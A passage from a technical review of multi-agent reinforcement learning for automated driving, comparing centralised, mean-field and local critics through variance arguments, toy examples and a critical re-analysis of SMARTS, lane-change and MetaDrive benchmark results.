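Lyu and colleagues distinguish two sources of this extra scatter. *Multi-action variance* arises because other agents choose their actions partly at random, and *multi-observation variance* because they have seen different things. At a junction, B's destination would contribute to the second kind. If B turns off in half of the cases that look the same to A, a centralised critic that receives B's destination gives A's policy two different scores for the same decision.

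### A critic that keeps up with the other cars

The centralised critic has an advantage over a local critic because it learns faster and goes out of date more slowly. Suppose B used to go 10% of the time and now goes half the time, while A also goes half the time. A local critic that hasn't caught up still scores going at 1.7 and waiting at 0.1. The average signal is then +0.4 when it should be −1, so A learns to go more often. The centralised critic's four values are still accurate, and B's recent actions determine which of them are used, so the average signal is −1 straight away.

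The problem can compound in longer tasks, because a critic also learns from its own estimates of later situations, and errors in outdated estimates spread to earlier situations. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice between critics as a trade-off. With limited training, a local critic tends to give a steadier but more biased signal than a centralised critic. They expect neither to be better in every setting. A local critic does better when the other cars' policies change slowly or when each update uses a great deal of data, as in the largest self-play runs, because it then has time to catch up.

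### Tests on small cooperative tasks

Lyu and colleagues checked the theory on tasks where all agents share one reward. In the Climb Game, two agents each choose one of three actions. If both choose the first, they get 11, but if one chooses the first and the other the second, they get −30. The third action never gives less than 0. While both agents choose at random, the first action averages −6.3 for both. The third averages 3.7 for one agent and 1.7 for the other, so both learn to prefer it. A centralised critic soon learns that the pair of first actions is worth 11, but each agent's policy update still averages over the partner's choices. In 50 runs of each method, agents with either type of critic settled on the third action and a payoff of 5. A single controller that chose for both agents always reached the payoff of 11.

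Amato points out that a centralised critic estimates the value of the agents' current policies, not of the best plan a central controller could carry out. This is also why a critic with all four payoffs at the crossroads doesn't lead two identical cars to take turns.

On most of the tasks, including Merge and easy StarCraft maps, the two critics did about equally well. The exceptions include Cross and Antipodal, where agents move to assigned targets in a plane and lose points for collisions. These resemble driving more than the other tasks, because each agent can head for its target for most of the journey and has to coordinate only briefly to avoid a crash. Agents with local critics learned both tasks reliably over 20 runs, while some runs with a centralised critic had trouble reaching a good solution. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to multi-observation variance, since positions in a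 plane vary continuously and the other agents can therefore be in very many places. In a later paper, they describe the gap as only slightly more pronounced than elsewhere.

Lyu and colleagues used Capture Target to test the effect of scale. Two agents chase a target on a grid whose edges wrap around, and earn a reward only if both are on the target's cell at the same time. Each agent always knows its own position, but its view of the target is blurred 30% of the time. As the grid grew in steps from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12, the centralised critic fell behind. The result doesn't isolate the cause. Lyu and colleagues argue that a larger grid increases only multi-observation variance, but it also means that the agents have further to travel before they can earn a reward and that the critic has more combinations of positions to learn.

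The Guess Game gives cleaner evidence about variance. Two agents each receive a random bit and try to guess the other's. They get 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise, or they can both choose a safe action and get 5. The safe action is best because guessing gives an average reward of 0. Agents with local critics learned to choose it reliably, while agents with a centralised critic did so less consistently. Increasing the size of the guessing rewards from 10 to 100 made training with the centralised critic more unstable, and larger batches of data reduced the instability, as expected if noise in the policy update is the cause.

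### Scoring an action or setting a baseline

The variance theorem covers critics that *score actions*, whose output replaces the return in the policy's update. MADDPG and MAAC both use such critics, but only MAAC comes close to the theorem's conditions. MADDPG follows the critic's slope instead of multiplying by a score, and the outdated actions it takes from its buffer can make even the average signal differ from that of an up-to-date local critic.

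PPO uses its critic as a *baseline*, which it subtracts from the rewards the car actually received. MAPPO does the same with a centralised critic. In both, the sampled rewards already include the effects of B's choices, so even independent PPO doesn't get the steady signal that a local critic gives when it scores actions. The table compares the methods at the crossroads when each car goes half the time. The average signal is −1 in every row.

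| What the program multiplies by the slope | Variance of the signal |
|---|---|
| local critic's score for A's action | 0.56 |
| the same, minus the local average of −1.5 | 0 |
| centralised critic's score for both actions | 5.88 |
| the same, minus MAAC's baseline | 3.06 |
| A's actual reward, minus the local average of −1.5 (independent PPO) | 5.31 |
| A's actual reward, minus a baseline that depends on whether B is about to go | 3.06 |

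The zero arises only because the odds are even. Among critics that score actions, the local one gives lower variance, as the theorem requires, while among baselines the better-informed one does. But PPO's critic makes its estimate before the cars act, so a centralised critic reaches the variance of 3.06 only if B's observation or destination reveals what B is about to do. If B's choice is effectively a coin toss, the extra information doesn't help and the variance stays at 5.31.

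McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, worked out when a better-informed baseline helps. They studied teams in which some agents learn and others, which the program doesn't train, follow fixed policies, much like social vehicles in traffic. They compared a critic that received only the learners' histories with one that also received the histories of the untrained teammates. Both give the correct signal on average. For a given action, and with the same sampled return in both cases, the better-informed baseline lowers the variance if

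ρ > σ_V / (2σ_Q)

Here σ_Q measures how much the action's value varies with the teammates' histories, σ_V how much the value of the overall situation varies, and ρ the correlation between the two values. Going at the crossroads meets the condition. When B is about to go, both the situation and the choice to go are bad for A, so ρ is 1, while σ_V / (2σ_Q) is 3/13. The variance of A's advantage for going falls from 42.25 to 12.25. Waiting fails the condition because it is worth more to A (1 instead of 0) exactly when the situation is worse, and its variance rises from 0.25 to 12.25. The baseline still helps overall, because its effect on going is larger.

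McAlinden and colleagues illustrate this with two learners and four untrained teammates. Each outputs 0 or 1, and they earn a point if all six match. The teammates mostly choose 0 in half of the episodes and 1 in the other half. If the learners choose 0 together 80% of the time, the better-informed baseline reduces the variance for that choice from 0.221 to 0.124. If they do so only 20% of the time, it raises the variance to about 0.26. The baseline thus tends to help most with the actions that a policy already prefers, so McAlinden and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that it reduces the variance over a whole training run.

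Their experiments mostly agree with the conjecture. Learning was faster in the matching game with the better-informed critic. In Stag Hunt, where capturing a stag takes two agents at once, this critic led to higher returns alongside all four types of untrained teammate, and the difference was statistically significant for three. In a StarCraft battle of eight units against nine, it gave significantly better results for all five types of teammate with one learning algorithm, and no significant difference with another. It was never significantly worse. These tasks are cooperative, but the formula concerns one return and one policy and doesn't require a shared reward.

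### The car behind the lorry

A simulator can also give the critic the true state of the scene, but a critic that receives the state without the car's history can send the policy wrong training signals.

Suppose car A approaches a main road, and a parked lorry will block its view at the junction. On the way there, A can slow down to look along the main road, but it loses 1 point for doing so. Half the time, car B is coming and will be hidden behind the lorry when A has to decide whether to go. As in the crossroads example, A gets 3 points for going on a clear road, −10 for going in front of B, 1 for letting B pass and 0 for waiting on a clear road.

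If A looks, it goes when the road is clear and waits when B is coming, which is worth (3 + 1)/2 − 1 = 1. If A doesn't look, waiting is worth 0.5 on average and going is worth −3.5, so A should wait, which is half a point worse than looking.

Now suppose the critic receives only the true state at the junction, and A has looked in half of the training runs. When B is behind the lorry, A waits whether it looked or not, so that state is worth 1. When the road is clear, A gets 3 if it looked and 0 if it didn't, so the critic learns the average, 1.5. Whether or not A looked, the critic's estimate of what follows averages 1.25. Looking therefore scores 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, and not looking scores 1.25. The policy learns to stop looking because the critic already has the information A would get by looking, and its estimate doesn't depend on what A remembers.

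Lyu and colleagues also proved that state-only critics can bias the training signal in this way, and gave a similar example. Two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. They can listen for it at a small penalty, and each time they hear it on the correct side with 85% probability. A state-only critic gives listening the same low value, about −18, however much the agents have already heard. But if both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they are almost certain to open the right-hand door, which gives a reward of 20.

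The bias appears only when the policy needs its memory. Lyu and colleagues say this is why MADDPG wasn't biased on its own particle tasks, where the latest observation was enough to act well. State-only critics also did well on many StarCraft maps, where units rarely need information about distant enemies. The bias occasionally helped. In a task where two agents carry a box to a near target for 10 points or a distant one for 100, state-only critics led the agents to the distant target, while unbiased critics led them to the near one.

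PPO has some protection, because it relies mostly on sampled rewards. If it used only those rewards and treated the critic purely as a baseline, the policy update would reflect the full benefit of looking. The lower the constant λ in PPO's advantage formula, the more PPO relies on the critic's later estimates instead. In the lorry example, not looking comes out ahead by 1 point when λ = 0. With λ = 0.95, the value in Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' driving runs, and no discounting, looking comes out ahead by 0.425, close to the true 0.5.

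The general remedy is to give the critic both the state and the agents' histories. The critic can then assign separate values to "B is hidden and A knows" and "B is hidden and A doesn't know". Lyu and colleagues proved that this removes the bias but gives the highest policy-gradient variance among the unbiased critics. In practice, this critic usually did as well as the others or better, and it clearly outperformed them late in training on a task where predators with limited sight chase prey. They recommend it as the default for an unfamiliar task. Amato notes that such critics are often easier to learn than critics with only the joint history, and that nobody knows exactly why.

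Because histories are long, a critic usually needs a second memory network to summarise them. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) shows that the critic can instead use the state and the policy's own memory, the summary from which the policy chooses its actions, and still give an unbiased signal. In simulated chases between two quadrotor drones, this critic learned faster and reached better results than one with its own summary of the history. It did only slightly better than a state-only critic, and that advantage appeared in an arena with walls, where a drone's past observations matter in the same way as A's look along the main road.

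### Choosing what to share

A policy's short memory is another reason to give the critic the state. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, studied a single agent whose memory may be the same after different histories, which they call aliasing. The SMARTS cars remember three frames, which could be identical whether or not a car had disappeared behind a lorry ten seconds earlier. A critic that receives only this memory, and learns partly from its own later estimates, can settle on wrong values even with unlimited data. Lambrechts and colleagues bounded the error after a finite amount of training, and found that the terms in the bound caused by aliasing vanish when the critic also receives the true state. Their proof covers critics that are linear in their inputs, not deep networks. Lyu and colleagues' theorems leave out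 this gain from shared information because they assume that local critics have correct values.

A program can also keep a centralised critic's accurate values and do the averaging itself. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes this for self-play in games with hidden information, where the players' interests can conflict. The critic learns the value of joint actions, and the program then averages over the actions that the player doesn't control. At the crossroads, B currently goes half the time, so the program would average −10 and 3 and give A's policy the same −3.5 as a perfect local critic. The variance of the signal would drop from 5.88 back to 0.56, and the critic would still learn from targets without scatter. Averaging over actions removes the multi-action variance but not the variance due to what the other cars have seen. It also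 takes a lot of computation with many cars, because nine cars with four manoeuvres each give 65,536 combinations of the other cars' actions to average over.

Other work gives the critic less information. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a critic that receives the states and actions of only a selected group of agents gives a lower total variance than one that receives everything, provided both are unbiased. Amato similarly reports that a version of MAPPO with hand-picked critic inputs could beat both standard MAPPO and independent PPO, though he adds that it is hard to work out which inputs are relevant.

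*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) shows that the critic can receive any signal that depends on the state, not just the full state, without biasing the policy's training. It proposes two tests of whether a signal is worth including. The first checks whether the signal is statistically related to the errors the critic makes without it, and the second checks whether it improves the critic's predictions of the return. In a driving simulator, a designer could run these tests on the destinations and assertiveness of the social vehicles.

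## What the SMARTS comparison of seven algorithms showed

Zhou and colleagues' 2020 experiment in SMARTS is the best-known driving test of centralised critics against independent learners. They trained cars with seven algorithms on the two-way road, the double merge and the unprotected intersection. MADDPG did best overall, which they attributed to the information its critic receives about other cars. That explanation is uncertain because the algorithms differ in much more than what their critics receive.

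### The set-up and the scores

DQN and PPO were the two independent learners. MADDPG, MAAC and mean-field actor-critic trained with centralised critics. In Networked Fitted-Q, each car shares information only with its neighbours in a communication network, and in CommNet the cars pass learned messages to one another.

All seven algorithms used the same observations (three frames, each with up to eight neighbouring vehicles and an overhead image), the same four manoeuvres and the same reward. The reward was a weighted sum of terms for the car's own state, its interactions with surrounding vehicles, and events such as collisions.

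Each scene came in two versions, one with only the learning cars and one that added random social vehicles, for six settings in total. In each setting, Zhou and colleagues ran every algorithm's trained cars for ten episodes and averaged the results. The table lists the collision rate first and the completion rate second.

| Setting | DQN | PPO | MAAC | Mean-field actor-critic | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
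| Two-way, learners only | 0 / 0.97 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0.8 | 0 / 1 |
| Double merge, learners only | 0.77 / 0.23 | 0 / 1 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| Intersection, learners only | 0.83 / 0.20 | 0.1 / 0.07 | 0 / 1 | 0.54 / 0.4 | 0 / 1 |
| Two-way, social vehicles | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.45 / 0.5 | 0.13 / 0.87 |
| Double merge, social vehicles | 0.60 / 0.23 | 0.02 / 0.98 | 0.42 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.17 / 0.8 |
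| Intersection, social vehicles | 0.92 / 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.32 / 0.68 | 0.62 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.7 |

Networked Fitted-Q did worst overall and never completed more than 30% of its missions. CommNet was in the middle. Without social vehicles, its cars completed 96% of missions on the two-way road and 70% at the intersection. In the three settings with social vehicles, they completed between 45% and 65%.

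The paper gives two results for CommNet at the double merge without social vehicles. The main text has a collision rate of 0.7 and a completion rate of 0.25, while the appendix has 0.46 and 0.45. The main-text figures match the appendix's entry for Networked Fitted-Q, so they were probably copied by mistake. DQN's collision and completion rates at the intersection without social vehicles add up to 1.03, which is more than rounding can explain if a crash ends a car's mission. Small differences in the table therefore deserve little weight.

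MADDPG has the highest completion rate on the two-way road and at the intersection when social vehicles are present, and it ties for the highest on both scenes without them. At the double merge it trails PPO in both versions, with completion rates of 0.9 against 1 in one and 0.8 against 0.98 in the other. MAAC nearly matches MADDPG at the intersection. Mean-field actor-critic completes fewer missions than PPO in five of the six settings, and in the sixth, the intersection without social vehicles, it crashes far more often than PPO.

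The completion rate averaged over the six settings is 0.88 for MADDPG, 0.77 for MAAC, 0.71 for PPO, 0.46 for mean-field actor-critic and 0.38 for DQN. The two independent learners, PPO and DQN, are further apart than MADDPG and PPO, and the three algorithms with centralised critics range from the highest rate to well below PPO's. MADDPG's lead over PPO comes almost entirely from the intersection without social vehicles, where MADDPG completed every mission and PPO completed 7%. Over the other five settings, MADDPG averages 0.85 and PPO 0.84.

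### Does shared information explain the lead?

Zhou and colleagues believe that MADDPG could have performed better at the intersection because information from other cars helped the cars learn to interact better. They argue that, because each driver's behaviour affects the others, this information reduces uncertainty and leads training in a more reasonable direction.

If this were the main reason, the other methods that share information should also do well at the intersection. MAAC does, but mean-field actor-critic completes 37% of its missions there when social vehicles are present, and Networked Fitted-Q completes 20%. CommNet's cars exchange messages, yet their collision and completion rates in that setting are the same as PPO's.

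PPO, which doesn't use shared information, did best at the double merge, finishing every mission when only learners were on the road and 98% of them among social vehicles. This is another scenario where shared information should help, because a car can't observe which exit its neighbours are heading for and so can't predict which way they will weave.

On the two-way road with social vehicles, MADDPG completed 87% of its missions and PPO 75%. This lead is also hard to explain by shared information. Every learning car there drives straight to the far end, so the critic gains little from knowing its destination. The social vehicles make the road less predictable, but the critic pools the learners' data and receives no observations from the social vehicles.

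Zhou and colleagues also compared how the cars drove, using scores for safety, agility (which reflects speed), smoothness, and the balance between steering and speed control. On the two-way road, the algorithms differed mainly in that balance. At the double merge and the intersection, they also differed in safety. The best agility score was lower at the intersection than on the two-way road, and the scores varied more between algorithms. SMARTS also defines measures of how often cars give way and overtake, which would have tested more directly whether MADDPG's cars had learned to interact, but the published results don't include them.

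### Cars that neither crash nor arrive

At the intersection without social vehicles, PPO's cars crashed in 10% of cases and arrived in 7%, so about 83% did neither. Those cars probably ran out of time before the episode ended. Zhou and colleagues confirmed from replays that this happened to CommNet's cars on the two-way road.

They may have been stuck in a standoff. At the crossroads from the payoff table, two selfish cars that randomise both wait 62% of the time. Alternatively, this training run may have gone badly and produced a policy that hardly moved.

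When social vehicles joined, PPO's completion rate rose to 0.45 and its collision rate to 0.50, and only about 5% of its cars neither finished nor collided. Zhou and colleagues state that all the algorithms score higher without social vehicles, but PPO's completion rate at the intersection was higher with them. The rise is also hard to reconcile with their explanation. Social vehicles add uncertainty because PPO's cars can't observe their destinations and temperaments, so if uncertainty had been PPO's main problem, its completion rate should have fallen. Social vehicles follow SUMO's rules and keep moving, which may have broken up standoffs among the learners. Or PPO's second training run may have gone better than the first.

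Recent work on merging also reports successes and crashes separately. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) trained automated cars to merge from a ramp among human-driven ones. Their reward penalises ramp cars more as they approach the end of the ramp without merging. In dense traffic, their method raised the success rate by 66% and cut the crash rate by 56%, each relative to the best rival on that measure. The best rival may differ between the two measures, because a car that never leaves the ramp is unlikely to hit another car but also fails to merge.

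### How much ten episodes can show

Ten episodes are few, and a policy can do well or badly in them by luck. A standard way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95% of experiments. For an observed rate p in n independent trials, the Wilson formula gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

At the intersection with social vehicles, MADDPG completed 0.70 of its missions and PPO completed 0.45. With n = 10, the 95% Wilson interval for MADDPG is (0.892 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 0.40 to 0.89. PPO's is about 0.20 to 0.73, so the two overlap widely. If both policies were equally good, two sets of ten trials would still differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

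The number of trials is probably higher than ten, because each episode contains several cars. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many, but PPO's completion rate of 0.98 at the double merge requires at least 40 missions, or four cars per episode. With 40 independent missions for each policy at the intersection, chance would produce a gap of 25 points only about 3% of the time. But missions in the same episode are not independent, since a crash usually involves two cars and a standoff can block everyone. The strength of the evidence therefore lies somewhere between the two calculations.

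PPO's leads at the double merge have the same uncertainty. The only gap between MADDPG and PPO that is clearly too large to be due to chance in the test episodes is at the intersection without social vehicles. Even with n = 10, the intervals there are 0.72 to 1 for MADDPG and 0.01 to 0.37 for PPO.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from testing one trained set of policies on ten episodes. Reinforcement learning starts from random network weights and explores at random, so training the same algorithm again can produce a much better or worse driver. Suppose one PPO training run in three produces a policy that gets stuck in standoffs. An experiment with one run per algorithm would then have a one-in-three chance of showing PPO far behind, and more test episodes would only confirm that this particular policy was bad. Several training runs would reveal the problem, but Zhou and colleagues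 don't report how much results varied between training runs.

### What else differed between the algorithms

Even perfectly precise scores wouldn't isolate the effect of the critic. The table shows how four of the algorithms work in their standard forms.

| Algorithm | Data it learns from | How it explores | What changes the choice of action | What its estimate of the return takes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
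| DQN | stored, from many past policies | a random manoeuvre now and then | a new estimate of each action's value | the car's own observation |
| PPO | recent driving only | the policy's own probabilities | advantages, with a limit on each step | the car's own observation |
| Mean-field actor-critic | recent driving only | the policy's own probabilities | the critic's scores for actions | the state, the car's action and its neighbours' average action |
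| MADDPG | stored, from many past policies | random noise added to the policy's output | the critic's slope | all learning cars' observations and actions |

MADDPG and PPO differ in every column, so any of those differences could explain the gap between them. MADDPG and DQN both learn from stored data but differ in the other three columns. PPO and mean-field actor-critic are the most similar pair, since they use data and explore in the same way. PPO had less information but did better in most settings, although the limit on the size of its policy updates could also explain that.

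A matched pair of algorithms would differ only in the critic's input, as DDPG and MADDPG do, or independent PPO and MAPPO. SMARTS includes two algorithms that could have helped form such pairs, but neither was among the seven compared. One is an independent actor-critic, which would have been a natural match for MAAC and mean-field actor-critic. The name of the other, "Centralized V", suggests a centralised critic like MAPPO's.

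The code also came from different sources, and Zhou and colleagues wrote their own versions of MAAC, mean-field actor-critic, CommNet and Networked Fitted-Q. The paper gives no reference for MAAC, so their version may implement the MADDPG variant of that name instead of Iqbal and Sha's attention-based method.

It isn't certain whether the cars shared a network either. The paper's example script for multi-agent training creates a separate policy for each car. In *Multi agent use same policy*, a forum thread about RLlib, the training library used in the SMARTS experiments, users discuss how to assign policies to cars. Separate policies give each car its own network, while assigning every car to one policy means they share parameters. If the experiments followed the example script, each PPO network trained only on its own car's driving, which is a handicap because PPO needs so much data. The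 large self-play runs of 2025 and 2026 used one network for all cars, so their results may not be a good guide to how PPO performed in SMARTS.

Tuning also affects results, since learning rates, batch sizes and exploration settings that suit one algorithm may severely hurt another's performance. The number of training steps affects PPO more than it affects algorithms that reuse their data. The paper doesn't report how long each algorithm trained or how much tuning it received.

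### Different rankings on lane changes

Two other studies from the same period compared algorithm families on lane changing, and their rankings contradict those from SMARTS.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Lane Changing of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a two-lane highway 520 metres long. It carried one to six learning cars and one to six simulated human drivers, depending on the traffic density. Each learning car received the average of its own reward and those of its close neighbours. They trained their own actor-critic method and three others for a million steps each, with two random seeds. The table gives the average reward per episode and its standard deviation for three of the four methods.

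| Traffic | DQN | Their actor-critic | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 47.5 ± 27.9 | 58.0 ± 9.3 | 32.0 ± 6.6 |
| Medium | 51.6 ± 32.9 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 19.3 ± 16.1 |
| Heavy | 48.5 ± 24.1 | 32.6 ± 8.2 | 5.1 ± 19.8 |

DQN beat PPO at every traffic density, and in medium and heavy traffic it also had a higher average reward than the researchers' own method. They prefer their method because DQN's rewards varied far more. In SMARTS, by contrast, PPO had a higher completion rate than DQN in five of the six settings. The exception was the intersection without social vehicles, where DQN completed more missions but crashed eight times as often as PPO.

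The result is not evidence for or against pooling information, because Zhou, Chen and colleagues describe none of the methods as having a critic that receives all the cars' observations. They call their PPO version MAPPO, but describe it only as a multi-agent version of PPO. The short training may explain PPO's poor results. It lasted only a million steps, compared with billions in the self-play runs, and DQN can learn from each step many times.

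Liang, Cao and colleagues (2022) compared five methods, some with centralised critics, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Opponent Modeling for Distributed Multi-agent Cooperation*. Their scene had four vehicles on a two-lane track. One moved very slowly, so the vehicle behind it had to change lane, which required coordinating with a vehicle in the other lane. The methods were independent DQN, COMA, MADDPG, MAAC and their own, which first learns basic driving skills and then learns when to use each one while predicting the other cars' choices.

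After 14,000 episodes in simulation, MADDPG still had a high collision rate, while the other algorithms had reduced theirs. DQN tied for the lowest rate but almost never completed the lane change, because the car behind the slow vehicle had learned to drive slowly and stay where it was. Collision rates alone would not have shown this failure, which resembled the excessive caution of PPO's cars at the SMARTS intersection.

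Liang and colleagues then transferred the policies to small robot vehicles on a real track and ran each method for 20 episodes.

| Method | Collision rate | Lane change succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Independent DQN | 1.0 | 0 |
| MADDPG | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| COMA | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| MAAC | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Their own method | 0.2 | 0.8 |

MADDPG led the SMARTS comparison but came close to last in Liang and colleagues' tests. The DQN cars avoided collisions in simulation but crashed in every run of these tests. Liang and colleagues suggest that DQN is less robust than methods that learn a policy directly. All three methods with centralised critics had higher success rates than the independent learner, which is evidence in favour of sharing information. But the only independent learner tested was DQN, the weaker of the two in SMARTS. The ranking of the top two methods is also uncertain. If each run counts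 once, Liang and colleagues' own method succeeded in 16 runs and the next best in 13, a gap that would often arise by chance.

MAAC did well in both studies, though they may have used different algorithms with that name. MADDPG ranked first in one study and near last in the other. Liang and colleagues gave every algorithm the same small networks, with 32 units per hidden layer, and equal settings favour whichever algorithm is best suited to them.

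### Comparisons since 2023

*On Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients and their Explainability for SMARTS Environment* (Mittal and Malte, 2023) describes a later, small student project that trained MADDPG and MAPPO on SMARTS scenes from a driving competition, including a highway merge and an intersection. On a crash-based score, where lower is better, MADDPG got 0.64 and MAPPO 0.72. MADDPG also broke fewer rules, scoring 0.22 against 0.72, while MAPPO needed slightly fewer steps.

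In their standard forms, both algorithms have a centralised critic, so the critic probably does not explain the gap. Mittal and Malte credit a change they made to MADDPG's replay buffer, which gave priority to experiences such as accidents and rule violations. They also ran out of computing time before training converged. The competition's top three entries scored between 0.24 and 0.32, far better than either algorithm.

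*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) also compares only methods that share information in training, so its results can't show whether sharing information helped. One rival is a version of MADDPG with improved exploration. The other adds demonstrations of good driving to QMIX, which trains a separate value network for each car and combines their outputs into a team value. Both additions are meant to help with exploration, which suggests that the rivals' designers saw it as a weakness of the basic methods.

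*COIN* has the most informative of the newer comparisons. Zhang and colleagues trained each method eight times and tested each result on 20 fixed random seeds, for 160 test episodes per method. The baselines included independent PPO, PPO with a centralised critic, PPO with a mean-field critic, and independent TD3. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destination, followed after the slash by the percentage that collided.

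| Scene | Independent PPO | PPO, centralised critic | PPO, mean-field critic | Independent TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, 30 cars | 70.0 / 18.0 | 65.7 / 24.4 | 70.0 / 19.1 | 72.7 / 21.8 |
| Roundabout, 40 cars | 67.0 / 10.5 | 71.6 / 20.2 | 67.0 / 13.3 | 81.1 / 12.1 |
| Bottleneck, 20 cars | 71.5 / 11.1 | 70.1 / 14.2 | 66.7 / 14.9 | 87.9 / 6.6 |

Giving PPO a centralised critic changed its success rate by −4, +5 and −1 points in the three scenes. Replacing independent PPO with independent TD3 changed the success rate by +3, +14 and +16 points, even though neither learner received any information from other cars. At the roundabout and the bottleneck, switching algorithms therefore changed the success rate roughly three or more times as much as adding the critic did.

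If Zhang and colleagues had compared only independent PPO with a TD3-based method that had a centralised critic, much of the gap would have looked like the benefit of shared information. The SMARTS comparison between PPO and MADDPG also changes both the base algorithm and the critic, since MADDPG, like TD3, builds on DDPG.

The switch from PPO to TD3 also changes more than one factor. Zhang and colleagues ran the PPO methods with the settings published for CoPO and the TD3 methods with settings common for TD3, for about a million steps. The success rates of these four methods had standard deviations between 6 and 17 points, so a gap of 4 or 5 points between two methods means little without many runs.

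Researchers now have better tools for separating the two effects. *BenchMARL* (2023), a library for comparing algorithms, sorts them by whether they learn from fresh or stored data and by whether the critic receives every agent's observations. Among the properties it lists, independent PPO and MAPPO differ only in what the critic receives. *URB* (2025), a benchmark for automated cars choosing routes through a city, includes the same pair.

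## Tests that change only the critic or only the reward

The effect of a critic's extra information is easier to measure when only the critic's input changes. Peng and colleagues ran such a test in 2021 when they evaluated CoPO, their method for mixing a car's own reward with those of its neighbours. They also varied the reward separately.

### Local and mean-field critics in five scenes

The scenes ran in the MetaDrive simulator and started with 10 cars in a parking lot, 20 at a bottleneck, 30 at an unprotected intersection, and 40 each at a roundabout and a tollgate. Each car controlled its own steering and acceleration. When a car reached its destination or crashed, a new car entered the scene immediately, and the old one stood still for two seconds as an obstacle.

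All the methods used PPO. Peng and colleagues trained each one eight times per scene with different random seeds. Each run lasted about a million steps, which is 55 hours of simulated traffic, or more than 2,000 hours of driving when 40 cars share the road.

They compared a local critic, which received only the car's own observation, with a mean-field critic, which also received the average state and average action of the cars within 10 metres. Including the actions should help in theory. At the crossroads from the payoff table, knowing B's action would cut the variance of A's training signal from 5.31 to 3.06, even if B chose between its two actions at random with equal probability.

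The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destinations and its spread.

| Scene | Local critic | Mean-field critic |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 60.5 ± 5.8 | 67.7 ± 4.2 |
| Roundabout | 70.8 ± 2.0 | 64.3 ± 3.7 |
| Tollgate | 82.9 ± 2.8 | 81.1 ± 3.1 |
| Bottleneck | 72.4 ± 3.8 | 67.4 ± 4.8 |
| Parking lot | 61.1 ± 2.8 | 54.0 ± 4.7 |

The mean-field critic helped at the intersection and did worse in the other four scenes. If the spreads are standard deviations over the eight runs, the 7.3-point gap at the intersection is almost three times its standard error of √((5.8² + 4.2²)/8), or 2.5 points. The roundabout's gap is in the other direction and is more than four times its standard error. Gaps of more than about two standard errors seldom arise by chance, and only the tollgate's gap is smaller than that.

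Later runs did not confirm the reasonable explanation these results suggest, which is that shared information helps cars where they have to negotiate with cross traffic and hinders them elsewhere.

### The same comparison in a newer simulator

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) reran the experiment in version 0.2.5 of the simulator, again with eight seeds and a million steps. It added a sixth scene, with a road network assembled at random from three pieces, and a third critic, which received the states of the four nearest cars side by side instead of averaging them.

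| Scene | Local critic | Mean-field critic | Four nearest cars side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 73.9 ± 9.2 | 71.6 ± 7.8 | 62.7 ± 12.5 |
| Roundabout | 64.6 ± 5.2 | 69.0 ± 4.8 | 64.5 ± 8.5 |
| Tollgate | 74.7 ± 15.8 | 48.6 ± 32.8 | 31.9 ± 26.0 |
| Bottleneck | 74.2 ± 15.9 | 65.3 ± 17.1 | 51.9 ± 17.0 |
| Parking lot | 20.9 ± 5.7 | 14.4 ± 4.9 | 4.7 ± 3.8 |
| Random road network | 83.8 ± 4.4 | 79.6 ± 4.7 | 75.4 ± 8.7 |

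The ranking of the local and mean-field critics reversed at both the intersection and the roundabout. The side-by-side critic did worse than the mean-field critic in all six scenes.

At the intersection, the new gap is only about half a standard error, so the rerun shows no difference between the two critics there. At the roundabout, the gap changed by 11 points between the two papers. That is nearly four times the standard error of the change, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain it.

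Li and colleagues attribute the different results to updates to the simulator, which had a larger effect than the choice of critic in some scenes. Independent PPO's success rate fell from 61% to 21% in the parking lot and rose by 13 points at the intersection. The reward may also have changed, because Li and colleagues list a small bonus for speed that Peng and colleagues don't mention. In *Code for Coordinated Policy Optimization*, the code released with CoPO, decisionforce asks users to install version 0.2.5 of the simulator and warns that agents' performance "varies largely due to the changes in MetaDrive environment".

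Results differ even between studies that use the same simulator version. *MetaDrive Multi-agent Environment Benchmark Results*, published by the simulator's developers, metadriverse, also uses version 0.2.5 and eight seeds. Its independent PPO runs reached 24% at the bottleneck and 4% at the tollgate, compared with 74% and 75% in Li and colleagues' table. The benchmark reports the highest success rate that each run reached during training, which should raise its scores, so this difference in scoring can't explain why they are so much lower. In the benchmark, the side-by-side critic beat the mean-field critic in three of the six scenes, including the intersection (75.7% against 70.8%).

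Zhang and colleagues reran these methods for their COIN study with CoPO's published code and settings, which gives a fourth set of results. The next table shows how many percentage points the mean-field critic gained or lost relative to the local critic in each set.

| Scene | Peng and colleagues | Li and colleagues | metadriverse | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | +7 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
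| Roundabout | −7 | +4 | +5 | 0 |
| Bottleneck | −5 | −9 | −9 | −5 |
| Tollgate | −2 | −26 | +10 | not run |
| Parking lot | −7 | −6 | +4 | not run |
| Random road network | not run | −4 | −2 | not run |

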